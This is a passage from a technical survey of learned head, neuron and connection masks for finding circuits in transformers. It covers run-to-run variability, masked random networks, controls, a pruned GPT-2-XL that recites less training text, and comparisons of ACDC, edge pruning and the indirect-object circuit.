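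Chen and colleagues found very different subnetworks across runs when they used the task loss. Twenty runs on the Mary-and-John task produced subnetworks of about 987 edges each, all with nearly perfect accuracy. Together the subnetworks used 6,560 different edges, but shared only 20. Adding a penalty for reusing edges from earlier subnetworks produced two that were both 100% accurate, with an overlap of 4.1%.

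The two subnetworks have 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500, and they share 96. Random choice would give about 46 shared edges, so the overlap is small but twice the chance level, even though the training penalised sharing. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance.

Chen and colleagues also argue against a shared core. The 11 edges common to all 20 subnetworks trained with the overlap penalty still chose the right name more than 90% of the time on their own, and three of those edges did so 86.7% of the time. When the researchers prohibited all three, training found no subnetwork above 80% accuracy. Although these results suggest a core, training found accurate subnetworks without the three edges when the researchers treated sentences that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary" as separate tasks.

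This shows that no edge is indispensable for either word order. The combined task could still have a core, because a model has to do more to handle both orders than to handle one. The contrast with the BERT study is partly a matter of emphasis. Bhaskar and colleagues found that nine of about 35 heads always recur and called them a core, while Chen and colleagues found that 20 of about 987 edges always recur and stressed how few they are. In both cases, practically none would be expected to always recur by chance.

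Repeated runs are also less likely to agree on components smaller than heads. Two masks can keep the same heads but different connections between them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which looks for circuits in models trained on protein sequences, repeated its search with five seeds. In one model, 149 of the 180 heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 individual neurons. Head selection can therefore be fairly stable, at least on a narrow task and with circuits that keep many heads (about 158 here).

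The result also depends on the choice of examples. Earlier work found that the circuits from a standard gradient-based method change significantly when the data are resampled. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits from four samples of 1,000, drawn from the same pool of about 10,000 examples. It proposes a gradient-based method whose circuits overlap at least as much across samples as the standard method's. The paper analyses each sentence template separately, because different templates activate different circuits. Chen and colleagues also found that a gradient-based method with no random steps chose different edges when they changed only the names in the prompts. A researcher who varies only the seed will therefore underestimate how much the result could change.

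### Claims that hold up across runs

One run is enough to show that a set of heads suffices, provided the fixed mask performs well on new data. This holds even if many other masks do equally well with different heads. But the result covers only the behaviour tested. The 12 BERT masks would have passed any test on ordinary sentence pairs, so each mask needs to be scored separately on other kinds of data.

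A single run also gives an upper limit on how many heads a task needs with the original weights. Further runs can lower that limit, but the true minimum may be smaller still. In the parity task, Merrill and colleagues describe a four-neuron solution that none of their five networks learned.

Showing that a head is necessary takes more evidence. Staying open in every run supports the claim, but only weakly if there are few runs. A head that stays open 55% of the time has a 5% chance of being open in all of five runs, and one that stays open 78% of the time has the same chance of being open in all of 12. Even a head that always stays open might be replaceable, because the optimiser may consistently select it over a backup. Researchers can test this by holding its gate closed and training the rest again, as Chen and colleagues did with their three edges. Removing the head from the full model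 instead tests whether the model relies on it when everything else is present. The three BERT heads clearly pass that test for the swapped sentences.

A closed gate in a single run is poor evidence that a head does nothing. On syntax, the typical Llama head that helped in at least one run failed to reach the threshold in about 60% of runs. Stronger evidence that a head is irrelevant would be that it stays below the threshold in many runs and that removing it from several different masks has no effect.

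The word "the" in "the heads for syntax" is justified only if the phrase refers to how often each head stayed open over a stated number of runs. Researchers can make such a summary very stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a procedure for image classifiers that uses 1,000 random deletion masks, and 40 repetitions of it gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973. But a stable procedure doesn't make the subnetwork unique. In the example with ten pairs of duplicate heads, the average over thousands of runs would also be stable, with every head open half of the time, but no single mask that solves the task would match that average.

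## Whether training the gates finds a behaviour or creates it

Researchers who train gates on a frozen model often reason like this:

1. Gate training left every weight as it was.
2. With the mask applied, the model shows behaviour B.
3. So the original model already contained a mechanism for B.

*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) presents a software library that trains masks over frozen weights or neurons to "uncover circuits" in a model. The paper defines a subnetwork as any subset of the weights or neurons, and a circuit as a portion of a model that performs some high-level function. By those definitions, any subnetwork that does the task is a circuit, so step 3 follows automatically. But step 3 then means only that some part of the model does the task when everything else is off. That part may never have done the task in the full model.

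Choosing the mask is a form of training, and the masked model is different from the original. Like ordinary training, gate training follows the gradient of a loss on data, but it has fewer and coarser settings to adjust. The mask carries information from that data, so the behaviour may come partly from the mask.

Suppose a model should answer yes when exactly one of two words, A and B, occurs in a sentence. Head 1 adds 1 to the score for "yes" if A occurs, head 2 adds 1 if B occurs, and head 3 subtracts 2 if both occur. The model answers yes when the score is above zero.

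| Open heads | Only A | Only B | Both | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 0 (no) | exactly one of them |
| 1 and 2 | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 2 (yes) | at least one of them |
| 2 and 3 | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) | −1 (no) | B without A |

Someone who trained gates on examples of "B without A" would find a perfect subnetwork by closing one head. The original model had the components needed for that rule but never followed it.

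### Masks that make untrained networks work

A network with random weights can't have learned anything, so any ability it shows under a mask must come from choosing the mask. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, put a trainable gate on every weight of small image classifiers and left the weights at their random starting values. One of these networks, with 266,000 weights, classified handwritten digits at chance accuracy, about 10%, both without a mask and with a random one. A learned mask raised accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 97.7% when they trained the weights instead.

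On a harder set of small photographs, a six-layer network with a learned mask reached 65.3% accuracy. Scaling up the remaining weights in each layer to compensate for the missing ones raised this to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% reached with trained weights. Zhou and colleagues argue that masking is a form of training, because closing a gate sets a weight to zero, and good masks tend to zero the weights that ordinary training would have moved towards zero. Masks can also overfit, and for two of the networks this was severe enough that the researchers had to stop mask training early.

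Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used straight-through gates to keep 30% of the 69 million weights in a random network. The masked network classified 73.3% of the validation images correctly, the same as a smaller trained network with about as many weights as the mask kept. That masked network's random weights had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign. With ordinary random weights, the score was 68.0%.

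The proposed explanation is that there are so many possible masks that at least one is likely to work. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough and there are $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none is good enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as $S$ grows. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits. The weights contain no information about photographs, so all of the masked network's information about them must be in those bits.

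A mask can approximate a desired weight using only random weights, because subsets of random numbers can add up to almost any value. Ten random numbers between −1 and 1 have 1,024 subsets, and near the middle of their range the subset sums are only about 0.002 apart. With 20 numbers, the gap is about 0.000003. Two consecutive random layers contain many paths from each input to each output, so a mask can keep the paths whose strengths add up to roughly the desired weight.

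Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended this argument to attention. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, so these two random matrices can play the part of the two layers. The value and output matrices form a second such pair. For a sublayer with $H$ heads and input width $d$, the queries and keys need a length of at least

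$$n \ge C\, d \log\!\left(\frac{8H\alpha^3 d^{3/2}}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a bound on the inputs and $C$ is a constant. The values need a similar length. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, some mask over the single weights then reproduces any chosen attention sublayer of the same input width to within $\epsilon$, provided that its weight matrices are not too large. The required length exceeds $d$, whereas in GPT-2 small the queries have 64 entries and the residual stream has 768. The theorem is therefore about much wider heads than real models have.

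*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* proves a similar result for whole transformers. Pruning individual weights can make a random transformer with $4L$ layers approximate any transformer with $L$ layers, if the random one is somewhat wider and pruning may bypass its normalisation steps. The pruned model can therefore behave very differently from the random model it came from. The paper also shows that, for any one weight matrix in the large model, two masks can prune that matrix identically but produce transformers that compute different functions. This is possible because half of the layers only need to pass their input along, and the matrix can be in one of those layers. Examining one surviving component therefore may not reveal what the pruned model does.

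Both theorems show that suitable masks exist, without showing that gradient descent would find them.

### How much a head mask can learn

A mask over the heads of GPT-2 small contains at most 144 bits, compared with the 61 million for the ImageNet network. Each gate also keeps or removes a whole head, so it can't assemble a new one from individual weights.

This puts a strict limit on memorisation. Suppose the gates have to fit $m$ yes-or-no answers chosen by coin flips. Any one mask gets all of them right with probability $2^{-m}$, and $N$ gates have $2^N$ masks, so

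$$P(\text{some mask fits all } m \text{ answers}) \le 2^{N-m}.$$

In the grammar experiments of Ahuja and colleagues, which used 48 gates and 100 examples, the bound is $2^{-52}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, so the gates could not have memorised arbitrary answers. The bound does not rule out memorisation in the digit classifier of Zhou and colleagues, because the mask has 266,000 bits and the labels of all 60,000 standard training images take up only about 200,000.

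A similar counting argument limits the error rate on new data, but less tightly. If a 48-gate mask gets 100 training examples right, then with 95% confidence it will get fewer than about 30% of new examples from the same source wrong. Showing that its error rate is lower than that requires testing it on new examples.

Head masks can't build a complicated ability out of random numbers, so the evidence from random networks doesn't carry over to them directly. But a small mask can combine existing parts in a way the full model never did, as in the example with words A and B, where closing a single gate was enough.

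Cao and colleagues measured accuracy while varying the number of gates on BERT from 72, one for each large weight matrix, to about 42 million, one for each weight in those matrices. With 72 gates, the masked model already did well at labelling parts of speech and at finding which word each word depends on grammatically. The usual probe, a small extra network trained on BERT's internal vectors, became much less accurate when limited to about 20,000 bits.

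The 72 bits don't include everything the method learned from the data, because Cao and colleagues also trained a classification layer on top of BERT. For parts of speech, that layer has 768 weights per label. The usual probe had the same layer, so the comparison is fair, but the layer could learn part of the task by itself. Gates that use a language model's own next-word predictions avoid this problem.

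### Untrained models and random masks as controls

To find out how much their method could learn without help from BERT's training, Cao and colleagues repeated it on two randomised versions of the model. One kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in all the layers above them, and the other was entirely random. These results use one gate per neuron:

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Entirely random |
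|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

BERT scored 93.4% on parts of speech, but the model with random layers scored 87.5%, probably because the label can usually be guessed from the word itself. BERT's trained layers therefore added only 6 points, so the 93.4% alone is not strong evidence that they represent parts of speech. They added 33 points for grammatical dependencies, which is much better evidence that training put something relevant in the layers.

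The abstract presents masking's lower accuracy on random models as an advantage over the usual probe. The detailed results show this advantage clearly in only one of six comparisons, finding names with an entirely random model, where the usual probe scored 53.3. The other five differences are within three points in either direction. At the highest penalty, the masked trained model scored 50.7 on names and the masked model with random layers scored 57.6, so a mask can be too sparse to show what a trained model has learned.

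Cao and colleagues also found that the surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers of trained BERT, earlier ones for parts of speech than for names, but were spread evenly when the layers were random. Anyone who draws conclusions from the position of the open heads should check that the same pattern doesn't appear in an untrained model.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapted this method to attention heads and MLP sublayers. It dropped the extra classifier and trained the masks to match the full model's predictions. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, masks worked much better on the trained network than on one with permuted weights. But they also worked to some extent on the permuted network, especially when the removed parts were replaced with zeros, so even a small mask can be a false discovery. The paper concludes that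 learned masks are "somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist" than its own method, which removes connections one at a time.

A trained model that lacks only the behaviour in question is a stricter control than an untrained model. Ahuja and colleagues trained such models on unambiguous sentences.

Comparing the learned mask with random masks of the same size tests whether any subset of that size would perform as well. The random masks should also keep the same number of heads in each layer as the learned mask, because removing heads from some layers does more damage than removing them from others. This comparison doesn't show whether the model could do the task before the gates were trained, since a learned mask beat a random one by 85 points even in the digit classifier, which had learned nothing.

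*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares heads within the same layer in this way when removing them from otherwise intact models. One model with 51 million parameters had learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four heads in its first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer left it unchanged.

### Held-out data and shuffled labels

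Testing on new data matters even when the choice involves only one head. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four language models and scored each version on 500 mathematics problems. In one model, removing one head improved accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. But they chose the best head for each subject using the same problems they used to score it, so luck inflates the gains.

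Suppose removing a head changes the result on 7 of a subject's 70 problems, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The average gain is zero, with a standard deviation of 2.6 problems. But removing the best of 50 such heads would gain about 6 problems, or 8 percentage points, by luck alone. Nguyen and colleagues later used training problems to choose which heads to remove, then tested those choices on separate problems, which is better evidence that removing heads can help. Gate training searches far more combinations of heads, so it needs separate test data even more.

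The held-out data should also include other kinds of text, like the Portuguese that exposed the overfitting in Sia and colleagues' translation gates.

To measure how much the gates can memorise, a researcher can randomly reassign the answers to the training questions, train the gates again and check accuracy on those questions. This shuffled-label test is essential for masks over thousands of neurons. For 48 heads and 100 examples, the result is already known from the counting argument, and a consistent but arbitrary rule would be a more useful test. The researcher could train the gates to make a model begin questions with an auxiliary that never occurs in the statement. If this works, the gates can produce rules that the model had no reason to learn, and finding a subnetwork for a more natural rule is weaker evidence that the model had already learned it.

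### A pruned GPT-2-XL that recites less

Language models can sometimes recite passages from their training data word for word. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested whether closing heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary prediction would reduce this. They put straight-through gates on the 1,200 heads of a frozen GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and trained them on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss was

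$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_h \operatorname{sigmoid}(\alpha_h),$$

with $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. The first term is zero unless the gated model predicts worse than the original. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens and always choosing the likeliest next token, produced the following $k$ tokens exactly.

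| | Open heads | WikiText perplexity | Memorised, k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| Learned mask | 471 | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| Random masks (average of 5) | 471 | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |

The learned mask closed 729 heads, lowered the model's perplexity on WikiText and cut recitation from 16-token prompts by 94%. The perplexity figures come from articles not used to train the gates, so the improvement isn't memorisation of the training articles.

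The mask seems more likely to have improved GPT-2-XL by adapting it to Wikipedia than by closing heads that interfered with a better general language model already inside it. The loss does not reward doing better than the original model, but the choice of the final mask does. Out of 1,000 training steps, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro kept the mask with the lowest loss relative to the full model's on that step's batch of eight passages.

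GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, so the model had a lot to gain from adapting to Wikipedia text. The study also pruned two Pythia models, whose training data did include Wikipedia. Their perplexity fell only from 7.56 to 7.32 and from 6.90 to 6.73, which are gains of about 0.03 and 0.02 nats per token, compared with 0.10 for GPT-2-XL. This difference fits the explanation that the mask adapts the model to Wikipedia text, although GPT-2-XL also lost a larger share of its heads.

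The study reports each mask's language-modelling performance only on the dataset used to train it. It doesn't report the WikiText mask's perplexity on ordinary web text, the source of GPT-2-XL's training data and memorised sequences. If the mask made the model somewhat worse on web text in general, that alone would make the model recite less.

A small loss of accuracy per token would be enough to explain the drop from 5,590 reproduced sequences to 315. The full model reproduces every sequence in the test by definition, so any change to the model can only lower the count. The pruned model also has to get 16 tokens right in a row. If each token stays correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the share of sequences still reproduced is $p^{16}$. This drop corresponds to $p = 0.84$, or about one changed token in six.

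Random removal suppresses recitation for the same reason. A model with a perplexity of 147 on Wikipedia will rarely produce 16 particular tokens in a row. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that a badly damaged model trivially fails to recite, and they base their case on the learned mask's better balance between recitation and language modelling. But they measured the two on different kinds of text, which makes the balance hard to judge.

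In the Pythia models, random masks reduced recitation about as much as learned ones. With 50-token prompts, the smaller model reproduced 4,770 of 20,000 sequences under the learned mask and 4,661 under random masks. The number of closed heads seems to matter more than which heads they are. This weakens the case that the learned masks target anything specific to memorisation.

The random masks used for comparison match the learned one in the number of heads, but the paper doesn't mention matching them by layer. For GPT-2-XL, the random-removal counts of 140, 330 and 910 also appear unchanged in a second experiment, which used masks from another dataset and left 642 heads open. Averages from different random masks are very unlikely to agree on all three numbers, so one set is probably a copying error.

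Some evidence suggests that the learned mask affects memorised text more than other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the two highest logits, which indicates the model's confidence in its top prediction. In GPT-2-XL, pruning reduced the gap from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised sequences, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. This is evidence against a uniform loss of confidence. However, the gaps on memorised sequences were unusually large to begin with, so any disturbance could have reduced them more. The paper leaves for future work a comparison with text that is equally predictable but not memorised.

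### Surviving heads that behave differently

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro propose that, on memorised text, many heads put nearly all their attention on one position, often the same one, which pushes the model strongly towards a single continuation. Pruning would weaken this shared signal. In GPT-2-XL, the share of cases in which an open head put more than 95% of its attention on one position fell by 30% on memorised text and by 7% on other text.

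Attention was also spread over more positions on memorised text, with average entropy per open head rising from about 1.27 to 3.53. The average could rise without any head changing if pruning mostly removed sharply focused heads. The paper rejects that explanation because the gates' loss doesn't include entropy, but gate training could still favour closing such heads for other reasons.

The paper's own totals give a better argument. Before pruning, the entropies of all 1,200 heads added up to 1,528. Afterwards, the entropies of the 471 open heads added up to 1,664. Entropy is never negative, so these 471 heads totalled at most 1,528 before pruning, and at least some of them must now spread their attention more widely. The same holds for the smaller Pythia model, where the total rose from 2,130 to 2,290 although 396 heads had closed.

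So the weights stayed the same, as step 1 of the argument from pruning requires, but the surviving heads behaved differently than they had in the full model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that closing heads changes the input to later layers, but they did not test this. They also say their account of how pruning reduces recitation "remains correlational". A direct test would keep the 729 gates closed and give the surviving heads the attention patterns they had in the full model. If recitation returned, the change in attention would be part of the reason pruning reduced it.

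### Enough for the task, used by the model, or formed for the task

Saying that a model contains a mechanism for a behaviour B can mean that some of its parts are enough to produce B, that the full model uses those parts to produce B, or that training formed them for B. These claims need different evidence, and a learned mask directly tests only the first.

| Claim | Test | Masked random ImageNet network | WikiText mask on GPT-2-XL |
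|---|---|---|---|
| The parts are enough | Run the fixed mask on new data | True | True for Wikipedia text |
| The full model uses them | Remove them from the full model and compare with layer-matched random removals | False, since the full network only guesses | Not tested |
| Training formed them for the task | Follow them through training, or retrain without the relevant data | False, since the weights had no training | Not tested |

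If removing heads changes the full model's answers, that is good evidence that the model uses them, but it doesn't show what it uses them for. In the example with words A and B, heads 2 and 3 are enough to implement the rule "B without A", and removing either one changes the full model's answers, but the full model follows a different rule. Backup heads can also hide the effect of removing a head.

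A mask can also leave out heads that the full model uses. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that on the Mary-and-John task, the methods it tested tended to miss heads that make the correct name less likely, even though those heads are part of how GPT-2 small computes its answer.

Evidence about why heads formed has to come from training. In Xu's code-word model, the activity of the four important heads began to stand out around step 800, just as the model learned to recall the code word. This timing suggests that the heads formed for that task, though they could have developed for a more general kind of copying that the task requires. Retraining the model without the code-word examples and checking whether similar heads still appear would help distinguish these explanations.

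## From a set of heads to an account of the computation

A learned mask lists heads that are enough for a task, and removing those heads from the full model can show whether the model uses them. Neither result explains how the heads produce the answer.

Suppose a mask leaves 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads open. They form up to 325 pairs in which one head could feed another, and the earlier head can affect the later one's query, key or value, so there are up to 975 possible links. The mask doesn't show which of these links matter, or what the open heads and the ungated MLP sublayers compute. It also doesn't show at which token positions each head matters, because a gate opens or closes a head at every position at once.

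### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, describe the result as "the canonical worked example of head-level circuit discovery". On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

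To find out which head feeds which, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. They run the model on the original sentence but change what one head sends to one later component, using the value from a sentence with three unrelated names. Everything else that the head sends stays as it was. If the gap between the two names shrinks, that link matters. Starting from the output and working backwards, they found 26 heads in seven classes:

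| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
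| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | copy the name they attend to into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | mostly names | copy the name once the name movers are gone |

A mask that left exactly these 26 heads open would identify the heads but include none of the table's other information. It would also make the circuit look bigger than it is, because the circuit has 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position.

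The duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on where the first "John" is, not the name "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences, and compared the drop in the gap between the names with the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with altered position information produced a drop at least 88% as large. With outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large as from patching the S-inhibition heads.

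An account at this level can also be used to make predictions. If the model avoids outputting whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a similar sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

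They don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they left the MLP sublayers running throughout. The model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP sublayer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. The MLPs therefore do something essential to the task that the circuit doesn't describe.

### Faithful and minimal, but incomplete

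Wang and colleagues propose three tests for a circuit. Let $F(S)$ be the average gap between the two names when only the components in $S$ are active and the rest are replaced by their means. Write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $C \setminus K$ for the circuit with the components in $K$ removed.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
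- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$, so the circuit and the model still match after the same damage to both.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in $C$, there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so every component matters in at least one situation.

Suppose a task needs head 3 and at least one of heads 1 and 2, which are interchangeable. The gap is 4 when the model has what it needs and 0 otherwise. As with any duplicate pair, the L0 penalty closes one of the two, say head 2. This table tests the mask that keeps heads 1 and 3:

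| Heads removed from both | Mask with heads 1 and 3 | Full model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask is perfectly faithful, and it is minimal because removing either of its heads destroys its performance. But it is incomplete, because the full model still performs the task without head 1 and the mask doesn't. This difference appears only when $K$ contains head 1 alone, and not when both heads are removed.

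Training the gates to match the full model's predictions wouldn't help, because the predictions are identical with and without head 2. The set of all three heads passes every test. It passes the minimality test because removing head 1 after head 2 is gone lowers the gap from 4 to 0. Minimality in this sense allows the set to include a backup head, while the L0 penalty discourages keeping one.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* ran almost this experiment on a one-layer transformer whose MLP computes

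$$1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x - y), \qquad \operatorname{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the outputs of its two heads. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. With both outputs at 1, a learned mask kept only one of the heads, and so did the paper's own search method. A ranking by gradients kept neither, because the slope with respect to each head is zero when the other is already enough.

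GPT-2 small has eight backups for its three name movers, and Wang and colleagues included them in their 26-head circuit. That circuit missed the full model's gap of 3.56 by 0.46. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups and the negative name movers, came within 0.1. The smaller circuit is more faithful, but it failed the completeness test when they removed whole classes of heads.

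The 26-head circuit isn't complete either. It has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no serious mismatch, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, 87% of the original gap. Most of those sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them. Every head passed the minimality test, some by as little as 1% of the original gap.

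Whether an explanation should include a dormant backup head depends on what the explanation is for. The backup contributes little to the undamaged model's answer, so an account of ordinary behaviour could leave it out. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour, or to predict what happens when other heads change, needs to know about it. In the example, training the gates again with head 1's gate held closed finds heads 2 and 3, so the two masks together contain all three heads. Chen and colleagues used the same procedure with three connections.

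### Learned masks against search by patching

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a search method called ACDC, which starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between components. For each connection, it replaces the value sent with the value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. GPT-2 small has about 32,900 connections when each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. In one run on the Mary-and-John task, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified.

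The paper compared ACDC with learned masks over components and with the gradient ranking of Michel and colleagues. It measured how well each method separated the connections in a hand-built circuit from all the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A mask over components doesn't choose connections, so the paper counted every connection between two open components as kept. The tasks were the Mary and John task, completing code documentation, and choosing a plausible end year in sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".

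| Task | Method optimises | ACDC | Learned mask | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| End year | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Code documentation | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Mary and John | task score | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| End year | task score | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Code documentation | task score | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

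ACDC scored about 0.05 higher than learned masks on all three tasks when both methods were optimised to match the full model's predictions, using KL divergence, but it scored lower on two of the three when they were optimised for the task score. Scoring components instead of connections is fairer to masks, and on that comparison ACDC's lead with KL divergence ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. The paper's appendix describes the overall results as "mixed", which seems right.

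These scores measure agreement with circuits that people found by hand, which may themselves be wrong. The circuit for Mary and John has 1,041 connections because the paper linked every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, and some of those links probably do nothing. Optimising the task score also produced subnetworks with gaps of more than 15 between the two names, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same sentences.

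### Gates on connections

A head may send useful information to one later head and irrelevant information to another. A gate on the head has to keep both or cut both. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a hard concrete gate on each connection instead. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on a corrupted prompt, component $i$ receives

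$$\sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where the sum runs over all earlier components and $z_{ji}$ is the gate on the connection from $j$ to $i$. Each component now has its own version of the residual stream, so the program must store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory. With gates on connections alone, training had trouble reaching high sparsity. The researchers therefore gave each component a gate as well, and a connection stays open only if its own gate and its sender's gate are both open.

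They compared the method with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. All three kept 3.4% of the connections on a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
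| Gates on connections | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The gates matched the faithfulness of ACDC's circuit with 2.65 times fewer connections. The methods were much closer on simpler tasks with one template or only two likely answers. The gates also recovered every connection in two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. These programs provide a ground truth to test against, but the circuits had only 10 and 15 connections.

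Bhaskar and colleagues left masks over components out of the comparison, saying that the ACDC paper had found them "much worse". That paper's results don't support a claim that strong.

Finer gates don't solve the problem of backups. Bhaskar and colleagues removed single connections from the circuit and, separately, from the full model. Connections that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit. But removing some other connections had no effect on the model and a small effect on the circuit, perhaps because the circuit lacks backups that the model has.

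The circuit is also not unique. Runs with 12 random seeds produced circuits that were almost equally faithful and sparse, but the overlap between pairs was mostly 0.5 to 0.7 by the measure that Chen and colleagues used. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap share between two thirds and four fifths of their connections. This is far more agreement than Chen and colleagues found with a task loss, but a sizeable part of each circuit still depends on the random seed.

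This matters for the largest experiment in the paper, on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The experiment produced two circuits, one from prompts with an instruction and the other from prompts with three worked examples.

| | Connections | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
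| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Connections in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Chance would give less than one shared connection, so the overlap is good evidence that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of prompt. The evidence for any difference is weaker, because some connections may appear in only one circuit due to variation between runs rather than the change of prompt. The overlap is 0.35 by the measure used to compare seeds, which is lower than between repeated runs on GPT-2, but the paper doesn't report repeated runs on CodeLlama.

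A thousand connections are also too many to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region, in which one head attends from "and" or "or" to the word before it, and a later head attends from the word after the operator back to the operator. They hypothesize that the two heads together compute the value of the expression.

### Gates on MLP sublayers and neurons

Haider and colleagues gated more kinds of component. They put hard concrete gates on whole attention and MLP sublayers, on heads, and on individual neurons in both kinds of sublayer, and trained all the gates together. Closing a sublayer also closes everything inside it. As with gates on connections, closing a component replaces its output with its output on a corrupted prompt. The loss combines the KL divergence from the full model, a term that rewards a clear margin for the right answer, and a penalty on open gates.

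The table compares the components left in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP sublayers. The pronoun task is to continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Method | Heads left | MLP sublayers left | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | gates on connections | 82 | 12 | 0.169 |
| Mary and John | gates at several levels | 34 | 6 | 0.466 |
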